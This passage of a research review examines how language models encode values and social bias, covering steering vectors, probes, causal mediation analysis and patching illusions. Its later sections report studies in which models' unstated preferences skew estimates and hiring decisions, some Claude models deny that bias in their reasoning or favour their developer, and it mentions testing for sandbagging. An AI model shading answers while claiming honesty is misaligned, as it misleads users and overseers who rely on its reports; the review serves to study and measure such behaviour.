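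The labels are a more serious concern. One argument can express several values, so the same text can contribute to several vectors. If annotators often find caring and equality in the same arguments, those two vectors will be similar regardless of how the model represents them. The researchers repeated the analysis with as many single-value arguments as they could find, which made up about half of the new sample. In Qwen, the fit fell from 0.46 to 0.32 for CAA and from 0.51 to 0.31 for SAS.

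They attribute part of the drop to the change of sample, because the fit of the unsteered activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12. But those activations come from the same labelled texts, so shared labels would have raised both fits in the original sample. The remaining fit is still well above the unsteered level. Paraphrasing every question and answer left the CAA result unchanged at 0.46, so the exact wording does not explain the fit. But paraphrasing keeps the subject of each argument, so topics could still explain it.

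The fit improves with model size within a family, rising from 0.25 to 0.46 between the 0.8B and 9B versions of Qwen3.5 and from 0.13 to 0.41 between the 1B and 12B versions of Gemma 3. Comparisons between families are less reliable, because the paper gives both 0.37 and 0.50 for CAA on Llama-3.1-8B, which would place that model either below or above Qwen3.5-9B.

Instruction tuning roughly halved the fit for CAA. This is consistent with the view that post-training changes what a model represents, but the comparison covers only one base model and its tuned version. Han and colleagues still found an arrangement similar to the circle in tuned models, in the part that intrinsic and prompted value vectors share.

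### Relevance and endorsement

*Steering Geometry* compares arguments based on a value with neutral ones, so a vector it finds for security may represent approval of security or just that the argument mentions security. Telling these apart would require arguments against security that discuss it just as much.

*BACH-V* shows the same limitation more clearly. The study uses its own set of ten values, including patriotism, equality, curiosity and rest. For each value, models wrote a short explanation of each of 800 sentences, 400 about the value and 400 unrelated to it. GPT-4o then scored every word from 0 to 6 for how strongly it brought the value to mind, and the researchers trained linear probes to predict these scores from activations. In one text on patriotism, "patriotism" scored 6 and "nation" scored 4. A text condemning patriotism could get the same scores, because they measure relevance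 to the value and don't distinguish support from opposition.

*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) builds cultural vectors for the two axes on which the World Values Survey places countries: traditional against secular-rational values, and survival against self-expression. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote dilemmas about family, work and law. In one, the choice is whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. Each vector is the average difference between activations for the same situation followed by one option or the other. Since the situation is the same on both sides, its subject cancels out.

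Adding the vector moved three small models towards one end of the axis, and subtracting it moved them towards the other. Dang and colleagues take this reversal as a sign that the vector has two poles, but it is weak evidence because a vector for a single word would also make that word more likely when added and less likely when subtracted. The better evidence is that the vector came from opposed choices in the same situation. ConVA's rewritten texts have this advantage too.

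### Transfer to new events and decisions

The probes in *BACH-V* could easily have learned to detect only the name of a value, because every relevant source sentence had to contain that name. *BACH-V* therefore tested them on descriptions of events. One of these, about children who find a diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it, never mentions curiosity. Across six models, the probes still responded most to events that matched their value. This is evidence that the probes don't just detect names, but a probe that detected only the topic would pass the same test.

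The researchers also steered the models along the probes' directions. Suppressing a value made a model less likely to judge an event relevant to that value and less likely to choose the option associated with it. Amplifying the value had the opposite effect. Steering had no clear effect on how the models judged abstract descriptions of the value, and the researchers suggest that abstract concepts act as stable anchors.

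A simpler explanation, close to an alternative the researchers mention, is that the models were already certain about the abstract texts. If steering raises the log-odds of "relevant" by 1, a judgement at 50 per cent rises to 73 per cent, but one at 99.3 per cent rises only to 99.8. The researchers removed events and choices on which the models were too certain, but the models still divided the abstract texts sharply into relevant and irrelevant. The difference may therefore come from how the researchers selected cases.

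Of these tests, only those in which the model makes choices give evidence about whether the directions guide its judgement. Even in those tests, making curiosity more prominent in the activations could lead the model to choose an option such as searching for treasure over going home without making it value curiosity more.

ConVA offers stronger evidence of transfer. Jin and colleagues tested it on 100 new open-ended questions per value, such as whether to celebrate traditional holidays at the expense of more personal or modern ones. Three people rated a sample of the answers from Llama-2-7b-chat. They judged that 79 to 87 per cent of the answers prioritised the intended value with ConVA, compared with 47 to 52 per cent with difference-in-means steering and 30 to 43 per cent when a prompt asked the model to play someone with that value. In automated tests, ConVA worked about as well when the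 prompt described a person who violated the value.

The questions require a judgement, so this result is hard to explain with a topic detector alone. But the vectors may only have made the model use words associated with a value. The steered model wrote that traditional holidays are "a source of joy and connection", and raters could mistake favourable words about tradition for a decision in its favour. The vectors also affected answers that had nothing to do with values. When applied to every question, they lowered the model's average score on four unrelated subjects, including astronomy, from 47.6 to 27.2 per cent. A gate that turned steering off for unrelated questions brought the score back to 45.5 per cent.

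Transfer between languages tests more directly whether the vectors capture values or only words. In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 12 Chinese social values, including the rule of law, patriotism and friendliness, by contrasting a choice that upheld the value with one that sacrificed it in the same dilemma. Vectors from Chinese texts also raised agreement with these values in English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish. Steering made free-text answers on a separate Chinese safety benchmark less harmful in all four categories tested. These effects would be unlikely if the vectors captured only a list of Chinese words.

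It is less clear that each vector represents its own value. The rejected option in these dilemmas favours short-term or personal gain, whichever value the dilemma tests, so all 12 vectors could share a direction from self-interest to duty, like the general compliance direction in the organisational study. Applying the vector for patriotism to dilemmas about friendliness would show how much of the effect is common to both.

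The cultural vectors transferred unevenly. In Qwen, steering along the axis from survival to self-expression shifted judgements in opposite directions in workplace and legal dilemmas, so the shifts partly cancelled out in the average. A priority that guided judgement in general would probably shift both in the same direction. But people also apply different norms at work and in court, so the opposing shifts may reflect how the axis works in those settings.

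### Trade-offs between values

A value matters most when it conflicts with another, so steering should change trade-offs in a specific way. In a simple model of choice, the log-odds of choosing option X over option Y are

Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ),

where xᵢ and yᵢ measure how far each option serves value i, and wᵢ is the weight of that value. With invented numbers, let X serve benevolence by 3 and achievement by 1, and let Y serve them by 1 and 4. If both weights are 1, the log-odds are 2 − 3 = −1, and the model chooses X 27 per cent of the time. Doubling the weight of benevolence changes them to 4 − 3 = 1, and the share rises to 73 per cent. If the two options were equally benevolent, the same change would have no effect. A direction for a topic or for good conduct in general has no reason to follow this pattern.

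Abootorabi and colleagues come closest to such a test. They steered Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B towards each of the 20 values and measured the change in accuracy on the test for each of the other 19. They subtracted each vector's average effect and each test's average gain, because some vectors have a strong effect on every test and some tests are easy to improve. They then compared what remained with the distance between the two values on the circle.

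With the activation-based methods, values close to the target on the circle gained more than distant ones. Across ten distances, the rank correlation between closeness and average gain was 0.33 to 0.83 in Qwen and 0.43 to 0.99 in Llama. With the training-based methods, the correlation was 0.08 to 0.20 in Qwen and negative in Llama. The activation-based result is the best evidence that the circle has some relation to behaviour, and it does not depend on the cosines.

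The abstract goes further and claims that steering suppresses opposing values, but this does not follow from the remainders. Suppose steering towards caring raises accuracy by 12 points on equality and 4 on dominance, and the average gain is 8. Subtracting the average leaves remainders of +4 and −4, even though the model also became better at choosing the dominance answer. Each test also offers a choice between a value-laden answer and a neutral one, so the model never has to choose between the two values. Topic vectors could produce the same pattern, because steering towards one subject would favour answers on related subjects.

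In the cultural study, steering the models along one axis also moved them along the other. The ratio of unintended to intended movement averaged 0.72 to 0.81, where 0 would mean that steering along one axis didn't move the models along the other at all. Dang and colleagues say this mirrors human data, in which the two axes have a correlation of 0.474 across countries.

The two figures measure different things. If both axes had the same spread, a correlation of 0.474 would mean that a country one unit higher on one axis is, on average, 0.474 units higher on the other. The coupling in the models would then be at least 1.5 times as large. Their ratio also does not reflect the direction of the unintended movement. Steering along either axis moved the models along nearly the same path, so both vectors may mostly represent one general tendency, such as a preference for socially liberal answers.

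Mittal and colleagues tested whether steering could change compliance with one organisational value without affecting the others. They steered towards one value at a time and divided the change in compliance with that value by the average size of the change in the others. A ratio well above 1 would indicate independent control. The ratios were −0.53 for Qwen, −0.14 for Mistral and 0.45 for Phi, so compliance with the target value fell in Qwen and Mistral. The test had only 16 scenarios per value, and a model that already complies with a value most of the time has little room to improve. Still, the vectors for Qwen and Mistral overlapped least and gave the worst control.

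## Whether an encoded bias affects what the model does

A difference between groups in a model's activations does no harm unless it changes what the model writes. For that to happen, an attribute such as gender has to change a representation, and that change has to alter the output. Researchers often test these steps separately, by showing that projections on some direction differ between groups and that steering along that direction alters the answers. Both findings can hold even when the model's answers don't depend on the attribute.

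### Causal mediation

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, studied gender bias in language models using causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics for tracing an effect through intermediate steps. They explain it with a drug that acts on a disease but also causes headaches. Some patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin affects the disease too. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is the mediator. In a language model, a change to the prompt corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or other component to the aspirin.

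For a prompt about a job stereotyped as female, such as "The nurse said that", their measure of bias is

y = P(he) / P(she).

A value below 1 is stereotypical. In their example, the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, so y is 0.14. When "man" replaces "nurse", the probabilities become 31.5 and 2.4 per cent, and y is 13.1. Let x be the original prompt, x′ the changed one, and z(x) the value that the mediator takes on prompt x. The three effects are

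total effect = y(x′, z(x′)) / y(x, z(x)) − 1

direct effect = y(x′, z(x)) / y(x, z(x)) − 1

indirect effect = y(x, z(x′)) / y(x, z(x)) − 1.

The total effect here is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. Researchers measure the indirect effect through a neuron by leaving "nurse" in the prompt and setting the neuron to the value it takes for "man", which is activation patching applied to one component. They measure the direct effect by changing the prompt to "man" while holding the neuron at its value for "nurse".

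A total effect of 93 overstates the stereotype, because "he" is the expected pronoun for "man" whatever a model associates with nurses. A model that assigned equal probability to "he" and "she" after "nurse" would still have a total effect of 13.1/1 − 1, or 12.1. A neuron with a large indirect effect on this test may therefore encode only grammatical gender.

Vig and colleagues ran another test that avoids this problem. The prompt "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" can continue with "was caring", which fits the nurse, or "was screaming", which fits the farmer. In a model without stereotypes, changing "she" to "he" should have a total effect near zero. On one set of such sentences, the effect was 0.25 in the small version of GPT-2 and 1.05 in the largest, compared with 0.07 in a small model with random weights.

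They then looked for the components responsible. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens, and patching ten of them had as much effect as patching them all. Most of the others contributed little, and many reduced the effect. Components of a real model can thus push the same answer in opposite directions, and the total effect shows only the net result. GPT-2 had no post-training that could hide a bias, so the study provides a method for studying hidden bias rather than an example of it.

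Amnesic probing, the erasure test introduced earlier, removes information from a model's representations to test whether the model uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) erased a word's part of speech from the representations of BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

Erasing directions tests whether the model depends on something along them, but not whether a difference between groups reaches the output through them. In the two-number model from the beginning, erasing the expertise direction created a disparity in the output, even though the model had treated the prompts alike before. Erasing information the model uses can also have no effect if another copy survives elsewhere in the model.

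### Contributions that cancel

The two-number model also shows how a bias can seem to affect an output that is the same for both groups. In this example, the prompts with activations (2, 1) and (1, 1) are about groups A and B, and the direction (0.6, 0.8) represents competence. The output is still the second number, so it is 1 for both groups.

The projections, 2.0 and 1.4, differ by 0.6, and steering by one unit along the direction adds 0.8 to the output. Multiplying the two figures predicts that group A's output will be higher by

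0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

But both outputs are 1. To see why, a researcher could lower group A's projection to group B's and leave the rest of the activation alone:

(2, 1) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.64, 0.52).

The output falls from 1 to 0.52, so the projection seems to matter. Replacing group A's whole activation with group B's leaves the output at 1, so the difference between the groups seems not to matter. The results are consistent because the whole difference between the groups, (1, 0), has a part along the competence direction and a part perpendicular to it:

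(1, 0) = 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.8 × (0.8, −0.6).

| Part of the difference | Size | Effect of one unit on the output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the competence direction | 0.6 | +0.8 | +0.48 |
| Perpendicular to it | 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.48 |
| Whole difference | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Changing the group from B to A has an indirect effect of +0.48 through the projection, a direct effect of −0.48 and a total effect of zero, with effects measured as differences instead of ratios.

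One interpretation is that the model doesn't use the difference between the groups. On this reading, the groups differ only in the first number and the output depends only on the second, but the competence direction mixes the two. The contributions of +0.48 and −0.48 then appear only because the researcher has split the first number, which doesn't affect the output, along two axes that each mix both numbers.

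But the same activations could come from a model with two paths that both affect the output and cancel each other out. One component might be biased and give group A a higher competence score, while another, perhaps a product of post-training, adds a correction that offsets it. The groups' activations and outputs are identical under both interpretations, so patching and steering at this point in the model cannot distinguish between them.

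Testing more prompts could show whether the model ignores the first number or computes a bias and a correction separately. If it ignores the first number, a prompt that doubles the groups' difference to (2, 0) changes the contributions to +0.96 and −0.96, and the outputs stay equal. If there are two separate computations, some prompts will probably affect one more than the other. A prompt that halved only the correction would leave group A ahead by 0.24. Researchers could also patch earlier components one at a time to see whether different ones produce the two contributions.

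The distinction matters to anyone who relies on the model's outputs being equal. An encoded difference is harmless as long as later layers don't use it. But if the outputs are equal only because opposing effects cancel out, an unfamiliar prompt or a little further training could make them unequal.

### The subspace-patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this problem can mislead researchers who patch a single direction in a real model. To patch from prompt A into prompt B along a direction v of length 1, they compute

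h_B′ = h_B + (p_A − p_B)v,

where p_A and p_B are the projections of the two activations on v. If the output then changes as though the model had received prompt A, it is tempting to conclude that v is where the model stores whatever differs between the prompts. But a direction can pass this test by combining two unrelated ones:

v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2.

The disconnected direction, (1, 0) in the two-number model, has different values on the two prompts but doesn't affect any later computation. The dormant direction, (0, 1), can change the output but has the same value on both prompts. The patch takes the difference along the disconnected direction and adds part of it along the dormant one, which activates a pathway that the model wasn't using.

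The competence direction is an uneven mixture of this kind, with weights of 0.6 and 0.8. If the weights are a and b, the patch changes the output by ab for each unit of difference. Because a² + b² = 1, ab is largest when the weights are equal, where it is 0.5. For the competence direction, it is 0.48. A search for the direction with the strongest patching effect could therefore return a mixture even when patching either part alone would not change the output. Some methods use gradient descent to search this way.

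Makelov and colleagues found the illusion in a task where a model has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. They found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier work had shown that this layer contributed very little to the task. MLP layers are especially prone to the illusion because the matrix that carries their output to the residual stream maps many directions to zero. On the same task, they also found a direction that further experiments confirmed was part of the computation. They argue that patching directions in the residual stream is less likely to mislead.

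They acknowledge that the illusion can be described equally well as two parts of a component that both carry the information and whose effects cancel. They consider this unlikely to be what is really happening, because their results suggest that almost every MLP layer between two communicating components would need such a pair. This argument is reasonable for MLP layers in general but less persuasive for social bias in a post-trained model, because training against biased answers could produce a part that cancels the bias's effect.

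In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the illusions that appeared in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The dispute is about when a direction that passes the patching test is a good explanation. It does not affect the arithmetic of the two-number model, where patching one direction gives one contribution and patching the whole activation gives the total.

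Fuentes and Mueller found that demographic details shifted projections on their expertise vector and that steering along the vector changed answers. But both findings also hold in the two-number model, where the groups' outputs are equal. To show that the shift affects the answers, they would have to patch activations from a prompt about one group into the matching prompt about another and check whether the answer changes.

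### Hiring decisions in realistic settings

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) provides better evidence that a hidden disposition can affect behaviour. Karvonen and Marks gave models real résumés from IT workers, changed the names to signal race and gender, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. In a simple version of the task, four open models recommended interviews for Black and White candidates at rates within 2 percentage points of each other.

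The researchers then made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only Yes or No. These gaps disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning first, but returned when the models were told to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Across all settings, gaps reached 12 points.

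The context may have exposed an influence that was already present. Suppose a name signalling a Black candidate always raises the log-odds of an interview by 0.5. If a model interviews 98 per cent of White candidates, it interviews 98.8 per cent of Black ones, a difference too small to detect with about a hundred résumés. If it interviews 50 per cent of White candidates, it interviews 62 per cent of Black ones. A context that makes the model less certain can therefore reveal a gap without changing how strongly race affects the model. Comparing the name's effect on the log-odds in both settings would show whether the influence had grown.

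Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. The race result is the reverse of the word-association tests, in which models linked "black" with bad things. It is also not predicted by the simplest version of the view that models hide their biases, which is that old stereotypes return when the hiding fails. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gaps, but the gaps were about as large after they removed it. The warnings against discrimination could also have made the models overcorrect. Every prompt included one, so the results don't show how the models would have decided without it.

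The models' written reasoning did not reveal the influence. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet chose to interview Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often, and its decision on 63 résumés depended on the demographic signal. Its reasoning for those 63 decisions never mentioned race or gender as a factor.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the open models' activations. They found directions for race and gender using a separate collection of invented scenarios, such as credit decisions, instead of the résumés. At each layer, they took a difference-in-means vector, divided each number by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length 1, which gave a direction u. They also computed b, the midpoint between the two groups' average projections on u. As the model ran, they changed the activation of every token at every layer:

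h′ = h − Σ (h · u − b)u,

with one term in the sum for race and one for gender. With a single direction, this gives every activation the projection b, whereas erasure would give it a projection of zero. The midpoint is a value closer to what later layers normally receive. In early trials, erasure left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 in all. It also lowered scores on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, by 0.1 points in Mistral, 0.5 in Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 in Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B. In settings without bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points, so the edit did not work by making the models accept or reject everyone.

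The intervention also worked when a college was the only clue to race. The models favoured members of alumni groups from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Using directions derived from explicit racial information in other texts greatly reduced this gap, which suggests that race accounted for much of it, although the colleges also differ in prestige and other ways.

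This is the opposite of what would happen in the two-number model, where moving both groups to the midpoint of 1.7 along the competence direction would change equal outputs of 1 to 0.76 for group A and 1.24 for group B. In the hiring task, the edit brought unequal outputs together. This is good evidence that the gap depended on information along the edited directions, especially since the directions came from different texts.

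The edited directions represent race and gender, so the experiment does not show that the models had a biased estimate of competence. A model could favour Black candidates without judging them to be more able. Representing a candidate's race is not itself a bias, and the edit did not isolate the later step that turned race into an advantage. The result also shows that no single remedy suits every bias. Neutralising race helped here, whereas Sun and colleagues reduced racial word associations by adding information about race.

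### Influence that a model does not disclose

Evidence about more recent models comes only from their answers. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's values influence its answers when the user wants unbiased ones, without assuming that a model acts on a value in every situation.

In their main test, the user asks for the most accurate possible estimate of something obscure, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user also mentions a bet with a friend. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, they will donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. Another version swaps the causes. The threshold is the model's own median estimate when the prompt doesn't mention a bet, so a model that ignores the bet should land on the good side half the time. With p as the share of estimates that do so, averaged over both versions,

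bias = 2(p − 0.5).

This score can also be read as the share of answers that the bet affected. If a fraction f of answers always lands on the good side and the rest land there half the time, the total share on the good side is p = f + (1 − f)/2, so f = 2p − 1. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, which means about 90 per cent of their estimates were on the good side. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, which means 58 per cent were.

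Betley and colleagues also tested whether the models disclosed this influence in their reasoning. Another language model sorted the reasoning by whether the tested model admitted a bias, mentioned a possible one, didn't mention bias or denied it. Nobody can tell from one estimate whether the bet affected it, so the researchers assumed that the affected answers were those in which the model was most open about bias.

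Suppose 90 out of 100 estimates fall on the good side, so 80 count as affected. Of the 90, 20 come with an admission of bias, 10 with a mention of a possible bias, 15 with no comment on bias and 45 with a denial. The first three groups total 45, so at least 35 of the 80 affected estimates must have come with a denial.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 often admitted to choosing an estimate for the sake of the donation, while the Claude models denied much of their bias. In one run, an estimate below 40 million spots would trigger the good donation. Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly describing its answer as honest. The researchers had only a summary of this reasoning, but they also examined the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, which acknowledged the influence even less often than the summaries did.

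The models may have been trying to please the user, who presumably prefers the good cause. Further tests suggest this explains part of the result. The bias was at or near its highest when the only thing at stake was whether the user and the friend had to run 200 metres naked. The Claude models still favoured the user, though less strongly, when the estimate only decided which of the two would pick the charity.

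In a more realistic test, the user said they were considering investing in a particular company and asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer, than when it was a competitor. GPT models showed no such preference for OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. Some models treated the question as partly about the named company, in which case a difference could be legitimate.

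This explanation applies less well to another question, in which the user quoted a tweet that tagged a company and asked whether any company would achieve human-level AI with language models. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still gave answers more favourable to their developer's approach when the tweet tagged Anthropic. But the researchers used only three wordings of each question, so the size of the effect may depend on them.

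This evidence is all behavioural. In the terms of mediation analysis, the experiments measure the total effect of a detail in the prompt but don't identify a mediator. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that the values are also partly inferred from the behaviour they are supposed to explain. They infer that Claude prefers Anthropic because this explains its answers, but something else, such as what the model has learned about each company's prospects, could produce the same pattern.

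Their test on leisure activities is less circular, because they measured the models' stated preferences in separate conversations. When a user asked for a random choice between two activities, the GPT and Gemini models and some Claude models tended to choose the one they had said they preferred.

Tests run without an app's system prompt may not reflect how a model behaves for the public. The system prompt in Anthropic's Claude app often greatly reduced the bias on the donation test, but Claude's reasoning still did not disclose the bias that remained.

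### Whether stated preferences predict behaviour

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether preferences measured in one set of conversations predicted models' advice, refusals and accuracy in others. To measure the preferences, they asked five unnamed commercial models to compare 72 possible donation recipients, two at a time, and to rank 36 of them in a single list. The rankings from the two methods had correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

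| Behaviour | Rank correlation with the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to support | 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Dividing $100,000 among the recipients | 0.80 to 0.91 in all five models |
| Refusing to give advice, more often for less-preferred recipients | 0.57 to 0.83 in all five models |
| Answering reading questions correctly when that earns the recipient money | 0.64 and 0.55 in two models, −0.24 in one, no significant relationship in two |

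The advice results are less surprising than the correlations suggest, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are similar questions. The prompt also described the choice as subjective, which may have led the model to give its own opinion. Still, a user who asked one of these models for advice would get an answer based on the model's preferences and might not realize it.

The refusals are more revealing, because no prompt asked the models to treat recipients differently. The models' reasons for refusing also varied by recipient. Three models described the donation as a personal decision in 51 to 61 per cent of refusals involving the least-preferred recipients, compared with 96 to 99 per cent for the most-preferred. But controversy about a recipient might lead to both low rankings and refusals, without either causing the other. Slama and colleagues acknowledge that their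 results are correlations and suggest using steering to test for a causal link.

The models' preferences had little effect on how well they performed. In the model with the strongest relationship between preference and accuracy, accuracy on the reading questions was 88.9 per cent for the least-preferred recipients and 89.5 per cent for the most-preferred, a difference of about 64 questions out of 9,427. Another model showed a negative correlation that missed the significance threshold set in advance, though it met the threshold on a smaller set of questions.

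They also gave the models multi-step tasks that required tools, including 53 from the general benchmark GAIA and 16 computer-security challenges from Cybench. They found no significant difference in performance between the five most-preferred and five least-preferred recipients. Each comparison had 1,325 runs per group on GAIA and 400 on Cybench. If a model solved half the tasks and the runs were independent, the experiment would probably have missed differences smaller than about 5 percentage points on GAIA and 10 on Cybench. It could not have detected an effect as small as the one on the reading questions.

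Slama and colleagues were interested in sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) but did not measure it directly. They kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so their results mostly concern automatic responses. They suggest that training to be helpful may override the models' preferences when the prompt presents a task as helping the user, or that the preferences may be learned associations too shallow to affect the quality of the work.

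Their results on performance agree with those of Zhou and Ackerman, who found that models wrote hardly any better for outcomes they ranked highly. Preferences can also fail to carry over when the later task involves a choice. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared preferences fitted to one-off decisions, of the kind used in behavioural economics, with preferences fitted to moves in strategic games. The one-off decisions implied more concern for a partner's payoff than the games did, and much more concern for the environment. Concern about inequality was close to zero in both. A utility that predicts a model's one-off choices well can therefore predict its behaviour poorly when the outcome also depends on another player.
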